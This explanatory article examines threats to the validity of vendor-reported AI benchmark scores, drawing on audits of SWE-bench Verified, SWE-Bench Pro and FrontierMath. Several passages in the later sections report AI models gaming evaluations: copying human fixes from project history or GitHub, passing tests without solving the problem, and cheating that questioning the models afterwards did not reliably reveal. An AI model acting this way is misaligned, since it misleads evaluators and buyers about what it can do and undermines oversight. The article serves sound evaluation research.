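# Validity threats in vendor-reported evaluations of AI systems

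## What a vendor-reported score is and what can make it invalid

A vendor-reported evaluation is a performance result that a company (the vendor) produces or publishes about its own AI system. The result is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. As in a standardised school exam, every system gets the same questions, and its score is the share it answers correctly. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports what people conclude from that score. A threat to validity is a specific reason why the conclusion might be wrong.

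Benchmarks have steered AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine, in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), traces a slump in AI funding partly to a 1987 speech benchmark, on which the leading AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. It traces the later boom in deep learning to a neural network's 2012 win on the image benchmark ImageNet. Companies now use benchmark scores to sell products.

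Vendors publish these scores in launch posts, technical reports, sales material and system cards, which describe a model's tests, limits and risks. Scores from other parties are often missing. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and found a third-party evaluation in eight. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs collected in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), only one party, not necessarily the vendor, had reported a result.

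Some documents contain both first-party and third-party results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that in 20 of 248 sources that appeared after a model's release, a model provider gave results for both its own model and other providers' models. The study counted only the provider's results for its own model as first-party, so a vendor's figure for a rival's product counts as third-party even though the vendor has a stake in that figure too.

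Vendors have ordinary reasons to test their own systems. Before launch, only the vendor and those it gives access can test the system, so any launch-day score must come from one of them. The vendor's engineers also know which settings the system needs, and an outsider who gets them wrong will report a score that is too low. Testing also costs the vendor less, because it already has the staff and machines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote AI 800-2, its preliminary best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, for developers as well as deployers and third-party evaluators. NIST considers these evaluations particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise, but says they cannot meet every evaluation goal.

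### The 82% claim

A hypothetical vendor sells an assistant for customer support. The vendor claims on its website that the assistant answers 82% of tickets (customers' requests for help) correctly. The figure comes from a single test. The vendor's staff wrote 200 tickets, the assistant replied to them on the vendor's own servers, and one employee marked 164 of the replies correct.

| Part of the claim | In the invented case | What a buyer would still need to ask |
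|---|---|---|
| System tested | A language model with the vendor's instructions, in the version of one particular week | Do customers get that version? |
| Tasks | 200 tickets that staff wrote | Do real customers write like this? |
| Harness (the software around the model) | A program that passes on each ticket, lets the assistant search the help pages and collects the reply | How many searches or retries did it allow? |
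| Machines | The vendor's own servers | Will the buyer's set-up run the assistant in the same way? |
| Grader | One employee | What happened to half-right replies? |
| Published number | 82% | Was this the only run? |
| Conclusion | "It will handle our tickets well" | Does the test bear on that at all? |

The score is 164 out of 200, and the claim a buyer draws from it is that the assistant handles support tickets well. This claim assumes that another 200 tickets would have gone much the same way, that a reply the employee marked right is a ticket handled well, and that the buyer's customers resemble the customers the staff imagined. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the score is accurate. The claim can also be true when the score is wrong, for instance because the employee used an outdated answer sheet and marked good replies wrong.

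### Four kinds of validity

Experimental social science has a standard way of sorting such failures. In 1957, the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal validity (whether the treatment made a difference in this specific instance) from external validity (which other people and settings the effect carries over to). He later recalled that many students at the time thought random assignment took care of every threat, and that he meant external validity to draw attention to threats that randomization doesn't remove. Campbell and Julian Stanley kept these two kinds in 1963, and Thomas Cook and Campbell expanded them to four in 1979. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in the chapter *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, revised the four into the version most researchers now use.

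The definitions concern cause and effect. A benchmark test has no control group, but the definitions still apply if one treats the system as the cause and its right answers as the effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the four definitions more directly, to trials that give some people access to an AI system, withhold it from others and compare their work. Its examples are useful for benchmarks too.

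Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether there is a difference and how large it is. Suppose the vendor adds that the assistant's previous version scored 79%, or 158 right answers on a different set of 200 tickets. The new version got six more tickets right. Two equally good assistants, each tested on its own draw of 200 tickets, would differ by six or more nearly half the time by chance, so the test is very weak evidence that the new version is better.

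A result has internal validity if the system produced it, rather than something in how the test was run. An engineer watching the test might resubmit a ticket whenever the assistant stalls. If this happens eight times and all eight tickets come out right on the second attempt, the engineer has added four percentage points to the published score, which would otherwise have been 156 of 200, or 78%. The *Principles and Guidelines* list similar problems in trials with people, such as a model update halfway through the study or members of the control group using AI without permission.

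The employee who graded the replies checked whether each one contained the correct information. Buyers want more than that, including replies that ask for a missing order number or pass an urgent case to a person. A reply can state the refund policy correctly without helping the customer get a refund. Grading only for correct information is therefore a failure of construct validity, where the construct is the ability or quality that a test is meant to measure. The *Principles and Guidelines* warn that AI can also raise scores through superficial fluency or length, and either could easily mislead a tired reader of 200 replies. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers, examines how often benchmarks fail to measure their construct.

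External validity is the extent to which a score holds for other users, cases, machines and times. Suppose the staff wrote only single-question tickets, and the assistant gets 82% of those right but only 55% of tickets that contain several problems. If 40% of a buyer's tickets contain several problems, the buyer would see about 71% accuracy, even though the vendor's test was sound for single-question tickets.

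Improving one kind of validity can weaken another. Shadish and colleagues give the example of researchers who standardise a treatment. They learn more exactly what they tested, but less about practical settings where nobody standardises it. A vendor makes the same trade-off if it writes only help-desk tickets with one clear answer, because grading becomes more reliable but the test is less like a real help desk.

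A list of possible threats doesn't show that a particular score is invalid, since someone can always think of another threat. Shadish and colleagues therefore ask how each threat would apply in the case at hand, whether there is evidence that it is plausible and not merely possible, and whether it pushes in the same direction as the result, so that it could explain some or all of it. If a buyer suspects that the grader was lenient, the threat would apply because an employee may give the company's product the benefit of the doubt. An outsider could check whether this is plausible by, for example, marking 50 of the replies again. Leniency would inflate the 82%, so it could explain some or all of that score. If the outsider found that the employee had been too strict, the real figure would be higher.

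### Validity belongs to a use of a score

Psychologists who build tests could rarely observe what they wanted to measure, such as anxiety or verbal ability, so they had to infer it from test scores. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They illustrate the point with a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Reporting this correlation needs no defence beyond a description of the sample and the conditions. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Whoever makes this claim has to show that the scores go up with other signs of tension and are more or less unrelated to things like career aims.

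"164 of 200" corresponds to the bare correlation, and "handles tickets well" corresponds to the statement about anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl asked test authors to report what interpretation they propose, how well they think the evidence supports it, and what that evidence is. They called a claim unsubstantiated unless the evidence is public, so that others can criticise it and offer alternatives. The invented vendor falls short of this standard if it prints only the percentage, however accurate. Vendors have one decent reason to keep test tasks private, since published tasks can end up in later systems' training data, but that reason does not justify keeping the grading rule private.

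Four decades later, Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two main ways a score can misrepresent the construct it is meant to measure. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct, as the grader's fact-checking did. In construct-irrelevant variance, something unrelated to the construct affects the scores. It can raise them, as when pupils taking a reading test already know the passage, or when a support ticket given to the assistant repeats the title of the right help page. It can also lower them, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers fail it.

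Messick adds that what counts as foreign depends on the interpretation. Typing errors in the tickets unfairly lower the score if the claim is about how well the assistant knows the product. But if the claim is about handling real customers' tickets, reading through typing errors is part of the job, and a test without them is too easy. The 200 tickets are therefore valid or invalid only for a particular interpretation of the score. The validity chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) likewise calls for separate support for each intended interpretation. Some theorists disagree and keep to the older question of whether a test measures what it purports to measure. The dispute makes little difference to buyers, since they always have a use in mind.

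Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, although users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on any one benchmark. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply the psychologists' view to AI by separating measurements, evaluations and claims. A measurement assigns a value, such as 164 of 200. An evaluation interprets that value in context, for example, that the assistant gets most staff-written tickets right. A claim then asserts or decides something about the system.

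Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by experts. They reproduce a 2024 table in which the AI company Anthropic presented GPQA scores under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. The same scores could support a much more modest claim. They argue that how much evidence a claim needs depends on the gap between what the test measured and what the claim is about.

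| Claim from a GPQA score | Parallel claim from the 82% | Evidence that the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The system accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences | The assistant will do about as well on further tickets by the same staff | The tasks cover the relevant topics, and conditions stay similar |
| It accurately answers specialised scientific questions more generally | It will answer most of a buyer's tickets correctly | Scores on the test go together with results on the other tasks |
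| It has general reasoning abilities | It understands customers | A worked-out account of the ability, and agreement with other measures of it |

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a score may support a narrow claim even if it cannot support a broad one. They are responding partly to critics who reject a benchmark once it fails to capture something as large as reasoning. They also allow that a test can be valid for a practical purpose when nobody quite knows what it measures, provided it predicts the outcome that matters. If the vendor could show that earlier customers' results had risen and fallen with its test scores, a buyer could make good use of the 82% without a theory of what it means to handle a ticket well. That evidence would be more useful than another thousand staff-written tickets.

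### Random error, bias and motive

If the vendor ran the same 200 tickets again, the assistant might get 161 right, or 167, because language models often answer the same question differently each time. This is random error, which raises scores about as often as it lowers them and shrinks as testers add tasks and runs. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree.

Bias is error in the same direction each time. If staff-written tickets are easier than customers' tickets, a test with 20,000 staff-written tickets will produce a very stable score that is too high. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, since a benchmark can reproduce the same score while missing part of its construct. For the same reason, adding benchmarks helps only to the extent that their errors are unrelated. Kearns suggests that many separate measurements should improve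 an estimate of a capability even when each benchmark has problems. But when one vendor has written, run and graded all the tests, the errors are likely to have a common source and will not cancel.

Bias can come from an honest mistake or from advantage-seeking, meaning a choice that someone makes because it improves the score. Messick allows for both in noting that test material may be familiar to some people "either deliberately or inadvertently". The classic example of an honest mistake is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to subtle, unintentional signs from the people around it, who expected the tapping to stop at the right number.

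Something similar can happen at the invented vendor without anyone breaking any rules. Suppose the assistant first gets 150 of 200 answers right. The team reviews the 50 failures and finds 14 where the answer sheet was wrong and the assistant was right. Correcting these raises the score to 164, or 82%. Nobody reviews the 150 passes because nothing there seems to need fixing, but the same answer sheet may have marked some wrong answers as right. If ten of the passes were wrong, the true count is 154, or 77%, so the published score is five points too high even though each of the 14 corrections was justified.

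A vendor can also seek advantage without lying. A marketing team that puts the most flattering of several true figures on the website is doing its job, but a buyer who sees only that figure will expect too much. Motive matters for assigning blame or predicting the vendor's behaviour, but it does not change the size of the error in the number. Shadish and colleagues think that critics identified most known threats to studies after the fact, because all researchers find it hard to criticise their own work. They would prefer researchers to anticipate the threats and measure them directly. For the vendor in the example, that would mean checking the passes as carefully as the failures.

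## What the tasks and scoring rules actually measure

Benchmark designers define the construct they want to measure, choose tasks to represent it and write a rule for scoring the answers. The hypothetical vendor made all three choices, perhaps without much thought, when it had one employee check whether replies to staff-written tickets contained correct information.

*Measuring what Matters* gives a rough picture of how often academic researchers go wrong at these steps. Andrew Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language-model benchmarks left 2,189, an AI model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. A reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each paper's construct, tasks, scoring and claims. When second reviewers assessed 46 of the papers, agreement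 was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include many vendors' own tests.

Most of the papers, 78.2%, defined what they meant to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were for contested terms, such as "harmlessness", which have several competing definitions or no clear one. Two teams that define such a term differently can each write a careful test and rank the same systems differently. "Handling a ticket well" is also open to different definitions. A support manager might count a ticket as handled when the customer stops writing, while the customer might count it only when the refund arrives.

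Of the papers, 12.3% chose their tasks entirely by convenience sampling, which means using datasets that are easy to get, and another 27.0% used it in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is poor evidence about arithmetic with larger numbers, where language models struggle. The invented vendor would have the same problem if it took its tickets from a staff training manual, because its writer probably picked cases with clear answers.

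The most common scoring rule was exact matching, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to a stored one. Of the papers, 81.3% used it at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. Exact matching is fine for sums but unfair when a right answer can take several forms. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rest give readers no help in judging whether one model's lead over another is more than luck.

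People can draw conclusions from a good benchmark that it doesn't support. The review by Bean and colleagues found that GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, is generally valid for measuring grade-school mathematics. But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and Bean and colleagues are less comfortable with treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

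### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Programming tests look safer than most because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's programmers have already resolved. The AI system gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The system never sees the tests used to score it. It passes if the tests that came with the human fix now succeed and the tests for the rest of the program still do.

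In 2024, OpenAI found that some of the tests in SWE-bench were unfair and some of the task descriptions were too vague. It had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. According to SWE-bench's website, the review was meant to ensure that the descriptions were clear, the tests correct and the tasks solvable. Vendors soon began to report results on the new set routinely in their launch announcements.

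OpenAI abandoned the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It selected 138 tasks that o3, one of its own models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

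In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one task is to change a diagram tool, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A working solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for things that weren't in the description. In one case, the human fix had resolved three issues at once, and the tests cover all three even though the task describes only one. Another 5.1% had various other flaws.

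The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If no system could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only about three points above the best reported score of 80.9%. Small gains near that ceiling would then be very weak evidence of better programming skill.

Systems can score above the ceiling, however, because they sometimes pass tasks that they should not be able to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns per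 task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement, which indicates that they had seen this material in training. OpenAI published examples but no count, so readers cannot tell from the audit how many points memory added to each model's score.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) instead. It was built at Scale AI, which also provides evaluation services to AI developers. It contains 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained projects, meant to be harder and more like those in real business software. Vendors mostly report results on the 731 public problems, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

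In July 2026, OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the benchmark, less than five months after making it, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, which gave 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for a single space where the hidden test expects two, so a system that follows the instructions fails.

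This audit also counted tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The other defects affect 23% to 25% of the tasks and should mostly cause correct answers to fail, which implies a ceiling of roughly 75% to 77%. The best system had already scored 80.3%, so some systems must have passed tasks that OpenAI considered unfair, whether by guessing what the tests checked for, remembering the human fix or copying it.

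OpenAI had a commercial interest in this verdict. It published the audit in the week it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. Its coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.5, had also scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder. This interest would be a good reason to distrust the audit if nobody else had found the same thing.

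### Scale AI's repairs

In October 2026, researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. Those 480 tasks are about two-thirds of the benchmark, far more than OpenAI's 30%, but the researchers also counted small faults, and nearly half of the 480 needed only a change to the files that run the grading.

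Most of the defects put the systems at a disadvantage. In 247 tasks the grading software or the test environment was at fault, in 141 the tests required something that the instructions never stated, and in 15 the instructions contradicted the tests. Only 56 tasks had defects that helped the systems, because the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests were too weak. Where the instructions were at fault, engineers rewrote them and left the tests unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, then had to solve the task from the new instructions before it was included in the release.

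On the 642 tasks that remain, the best system (Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code) scores 99.4%, failing four. Some of the rise from 80.3% is clearly due to the repairs. A single fault in the old grading software had failed 44 runs by two models, and after the repair it failed none. But the repairs don't explain the whole rise, because newer models took the new test and the team also removed some tasks and added missing details to others. The human fixes are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues warn that their precautions stop a system from looking up a fix during the test but not from remembering one.

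A score of 99.4% is little evidence that a vendor's system is more capable than one that scores 99.1%. Dan and colleagues themselves say that small differences among the strongest systems no longer reflect differences in capability. They put 51 of the harder tasks into a separate set, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

### Wrong answers marked right

OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that o3 had failed at least some of the time, so it could find correct answers that the grader had marked wrong but would mostly miss wrong answers marked right. The invented vendor's recheck of its assistant's failures had the same limitation.

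METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, did examine fixes that passed. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing who or what had written each one. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68% of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had adopted. Even after METR adjusted for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

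Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the issue or broke other parts of the program, but maintainers rejected others for poor style. The models also had no chance to respond to comments and try again, as a human programmer would. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue. This finding and the 82 flawed tasks in OpenAI's audit can both be true, because OpenAI checked whether a task's tests would reject some correct solution, while METR checked whether the particular fixes that failed were correct. Tests that would unfairly reject a correct solution can also reject fixes that are wrong.

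To correct a score for marking errors, one needs to know how often the grader errs in each direction. Let a be the system's true accuracy, n the share of correct answers that the grader marks wrong, and p the share of wrong answers that it marks right. The observed score is then

observed = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)p

If a grader rejects a fraction n of correct answers and accepts a fraction p of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy a has an expected observed score of a(1 − n) + (1 − a)p. The first term covers the correct answers the grader accepts, and the second covers the wrong answers it accepts. Solving for the true accuracy gives a = (observed − p) / (1 − n − p).

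If the invented vendor's employee fails 2% of correct replies (n) and passes 40% of wrong ones (p), the observed 82% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 72%. These rates are plausible if the employee is tired and passes replies that sound right. Of the 200 tickets, the assistant answered about 145 correctly and 55 wrongly. The employee passed 142 of the correct answers and 22 of the wrong ones, for a total of 164, or 82%.

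| Correct answers marked wrong (n) | Wrong answers marked right (p) | True accuracy behind an observed 82% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 82% |
| 2% | 40% | 72% |
| 10% | 2% | 91% |
| 2% | 10% | 82% |
| 10% | 40% | 84% |

In the last two rows the errors nearly cancel, so a score can be about right even though the marking is poor. The two error rates can differ widely and still cancel because a good system gives many more right answers than wrong ones. At 82% accuracy, failing 1% of the right answers lowers the score about as much as passing 4.6% of the wrong ones raises it. Harsh marking therefore lowers the scores of strong systems most, while lenient marking raises those of weak systems most.

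An auditor who rechecks the vendor's passes measures the share of passes that are wrong, which differs from p, the share of wrong answers that were passed. In the 72% case, 22 of the 164 passes are wrong, or 13%, although the employee passed 40% of the wrong answers. METR's "roughly half" is also a share of passes, so using it as p in the formula would be a mistake.

Marking errors also shrink the gaps between systems, multiplying them by 1 − n − p. With n = 2% and p = 40%, a true lead of ten points is measured as 5.8. This assumes the grader has the same error rates for both systems. If one system writes more convincing wrong answers, the grader accepts more of them, which raises that system's p and can let it outscore a more accurate one.

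Datacurve, a startup with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro. As VentureBeat reported in May 2026, it drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and used an AI judge to decide which solutions worked. The benchmark's grader and the judge disagreed on about a third of the attempts. VentureBeat says the grader rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. These figures are almost certainly shares of all attempts rather than n and p, because they add up to about a third. If they were n and p, the overall error rate would lie between them. As shares of all attempts, they would mean that the grader understated the systems' accuracy by about 15 points on average.

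Datacurve gains if people lose faith in SWE-Bench Pro, and an AI judge also makes mistakes. But the direction of the error matches what Scale AI's own researchers found five months later. Datacurve reports much lower error rates for DeepSWE, 0.3% and 1.1%. The research group Epoch AI says that DeepSWE's tasks are written from scratch and that its hand-written graders check how the program behaves without requiring a specific implementation.

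### Passing without doing the task

The invented assistant can search the vendor's help pages. If someone had saved the answer sheet in the same folder, the assistant could find it and copy the answers. The replies would be correct and the employee would be right to pass them, so the formula above would not reveal a problem. But the score would still not predict performance on real tickets, which don't come with an answer sheet.

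Some coding benchmarks have let systems look up the answer. A software project normally keeps a record of every past change. If a benchmark rolls the code back but leaves later changes in the record, a system can find the human fix there. The company behind the coding model IQuest-Coder first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, above the 80.9% that OpenAI later gave as the best score. According to the technical review *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the company had used outdated test environments with this flaw. It reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, a drop equal to 26 of the 500 tasks. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), by another vendor, describes the same flaw and warns that it can inflate scores. That vendor switched to the corrected environment for its evaluation.

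The effect can be much larger on other tests. *Hodoscope* (2026) reports scores on Commit0, a benchmark in which systems rewrite code that the designers have removed, before and after the maintainers blocked access to the project history. MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50.0% to 18.8% and lost its lead of almost 19 points over DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner. Four other models lost about 12 points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a set of only 16 tasks. If so, those four models each lost two tasks, which could partly be chance, but MiniMax-M2.5 lost five.

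Striking out every copied answer usually overcorrects such a score. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. It therefore lost 114 tasks, or about 16 points on the 731-task benchmark, whereas striking out all 351 would have lowered its score by 48 points. The same caution applies to Datacurve's finding, reported by VentureBeat, that copied fixes made up about 18% of the passes of Claude Opus 4.7 and 25% of those of Claude Opus 4.6. Datacurve did not see GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 copy fixes, so the flaw affected comparisons between vendors as well as individual scores.

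For this reason, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI systems, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The switch changed the tasks and the grading as well as the opportunity to copy, so copying may not explain the whole change.

In other tests, cheating has little effect on scores. NIST searched its own logs for systems that had looked up a solution or gamed the grader by passing the tests without solving the problem. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it found that o3 had used a later version of the code in two tasks and o4-mini had gamed the tests in five. This added 0.4 points to o3's score and 1 point to o4-mini's. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones, so a high rate of attempted cheating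 does not by itself mean that a score is inflated.

Sometimes the rule for scoring cheating determines the result almost entirely. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The last figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three estimates robust. If a vendor reported one of them without saying how it scored cheating, readers would learn almost nothing from it.

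The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cybersecurity tests. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal the cheating. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability score, and it acknowledges that this review may get harder as models improve.

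Removing the opportunity to look up the fix is easier. For its own runs of the benchmark, described in *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI deletes all project history after the original issue and cuts off network access. Dan and colleagues did much the same. Closing the network stopped Claude Opus 5 from contacting code-hosting sites, which it had done in 32 of 642 runs, and from downloading the task's own project, which it had done in 25 of those 32.

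## Who writes, owns and has seen the test

Cutting off the network stops a system from looking up answers during a test, but it has no effect on answers that were in its training data or on what the vendor's engineers already knew about the test. Both depend on who writes the tasks, who pays for them, who sees questions or answers early, and who decides when to retire or replace the test. The invented support vendor does all of this itself, while elsewhere several organisations may share the work. Each of these powers can raise a vendor's score even if no one intends to cheat.

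Staff who write the tickets know the help pages, so they tend to write tickets that the help pages answer. They also discard some drafts. Suppose they wrote 230 tickets, tried them on the assistant and dropped 30 that seemed unclear. The assistant had got 20 of those 30 wrong. As when the team corrected its answer sheet, staff rechecked only the tickets that went wrong. The assistant would have scored 174 out of 230, or 76%, on all the drafts, instead of the 82% it scored on the remaining 200. Some of the 30 were badly written, but many customers' tickets are too.

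A company that pays for a benchmark can influence the results without changing any tasks, because it chooses which ability to test. It will usually pay to measure an ability it is developing and hopes to sell. Its product may then do well on a sound test that doesn't measure its weaknesses. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks. It found that many benchmarks come from industry and centre on tasks with high economic potential, and that companies use the scores to attract customers and investors. It also found that publishing a new model brings greater rewards than evaluating one carefully. The review left out most papers that only use or propose benchmarks, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often problems occur.

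Seeing the test early helps a vendor even if no task enters the training data. Suppose the vendor builds five versions of the assistant, each of which would get 79% of such tickets right in the long run. It tries all five on the 200 tickets and sells the one that scores highest. If their chance errors are unrelated, that version will score about 82% on average, although it is no better than the other four. Versions of one model usually fail many of the same tickets, so the actual increase in score would be smaller.

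Retiring tests can also bias a vendor's results, but more slowly. A vendor is most likely to inspect a benchmark when its own scores stall, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Because most benchmarks have flaws, it will usually find some and can honestly recommend a different test. It has less reason to look for flaws in a test where it scores well. After several rounds, the remaining tests may be mostly ones that favor the vendor, even if every decision to drop a test was correct.

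### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model with a score of just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, also dated 20 December, acknowledged OpenAI's support, which neither organisation had publicly mentioned before. In January 2025, the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about this support either.

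Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and the solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems that Epoch was finalising and would withhold from OpenAI. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

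Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. Even then, it did not explain who owned the problems or had access to them. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch admitted that it had not done so systematically.

Replying to the forum post, an Epoch employee said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 and had not trained on anything derived from it. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the 25% score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen. Other commenters thought the main problem was that a company that can run the benchmark whenever it likes can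 try many small experimental models on it and keep whatever changes raise the score, even if it never trains on the problems.

The economist Paul Romer objected to the held-out set too, pointing out in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would also own and see those questions and would lack only Epoch's solutions. A company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them or collect similar problems for training. This is a fair criticism of the terms, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did either.

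OpenAI's publicly released o3 model scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025 (Gülen, 2025). To explain the difference from OpenAI's result, Epoch said that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing or a different set of problems (Gizmo Tech Guru, *Behind the Numbers*, 2025). The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier o3 on another benchmark, said the released model was different. An OpenAI employee quoted by BusinessGhana said much the same.

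| | OpenAI's figure, December 2024 | Epoch's figure, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Just over 25% | About 10% |
| Model | A pre-release o3 | The released o3, adjusted for speed and everyday use |
| Computing per problem | "Aggressive", in the words of OpenAI's research chief | Probably less |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch's own |
| Problems | Possibly an earlier set of 180 | 290 |

Both figures may well be accurate. OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch's 10%, although the higher one got the attention. Because the tests differed in so many ways at once, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the 15-point gap. The gap also doesn't measure how much access to the problems helped OpenAI. It does show that people who expected a model that scored 25% could not get one when o3 came out.

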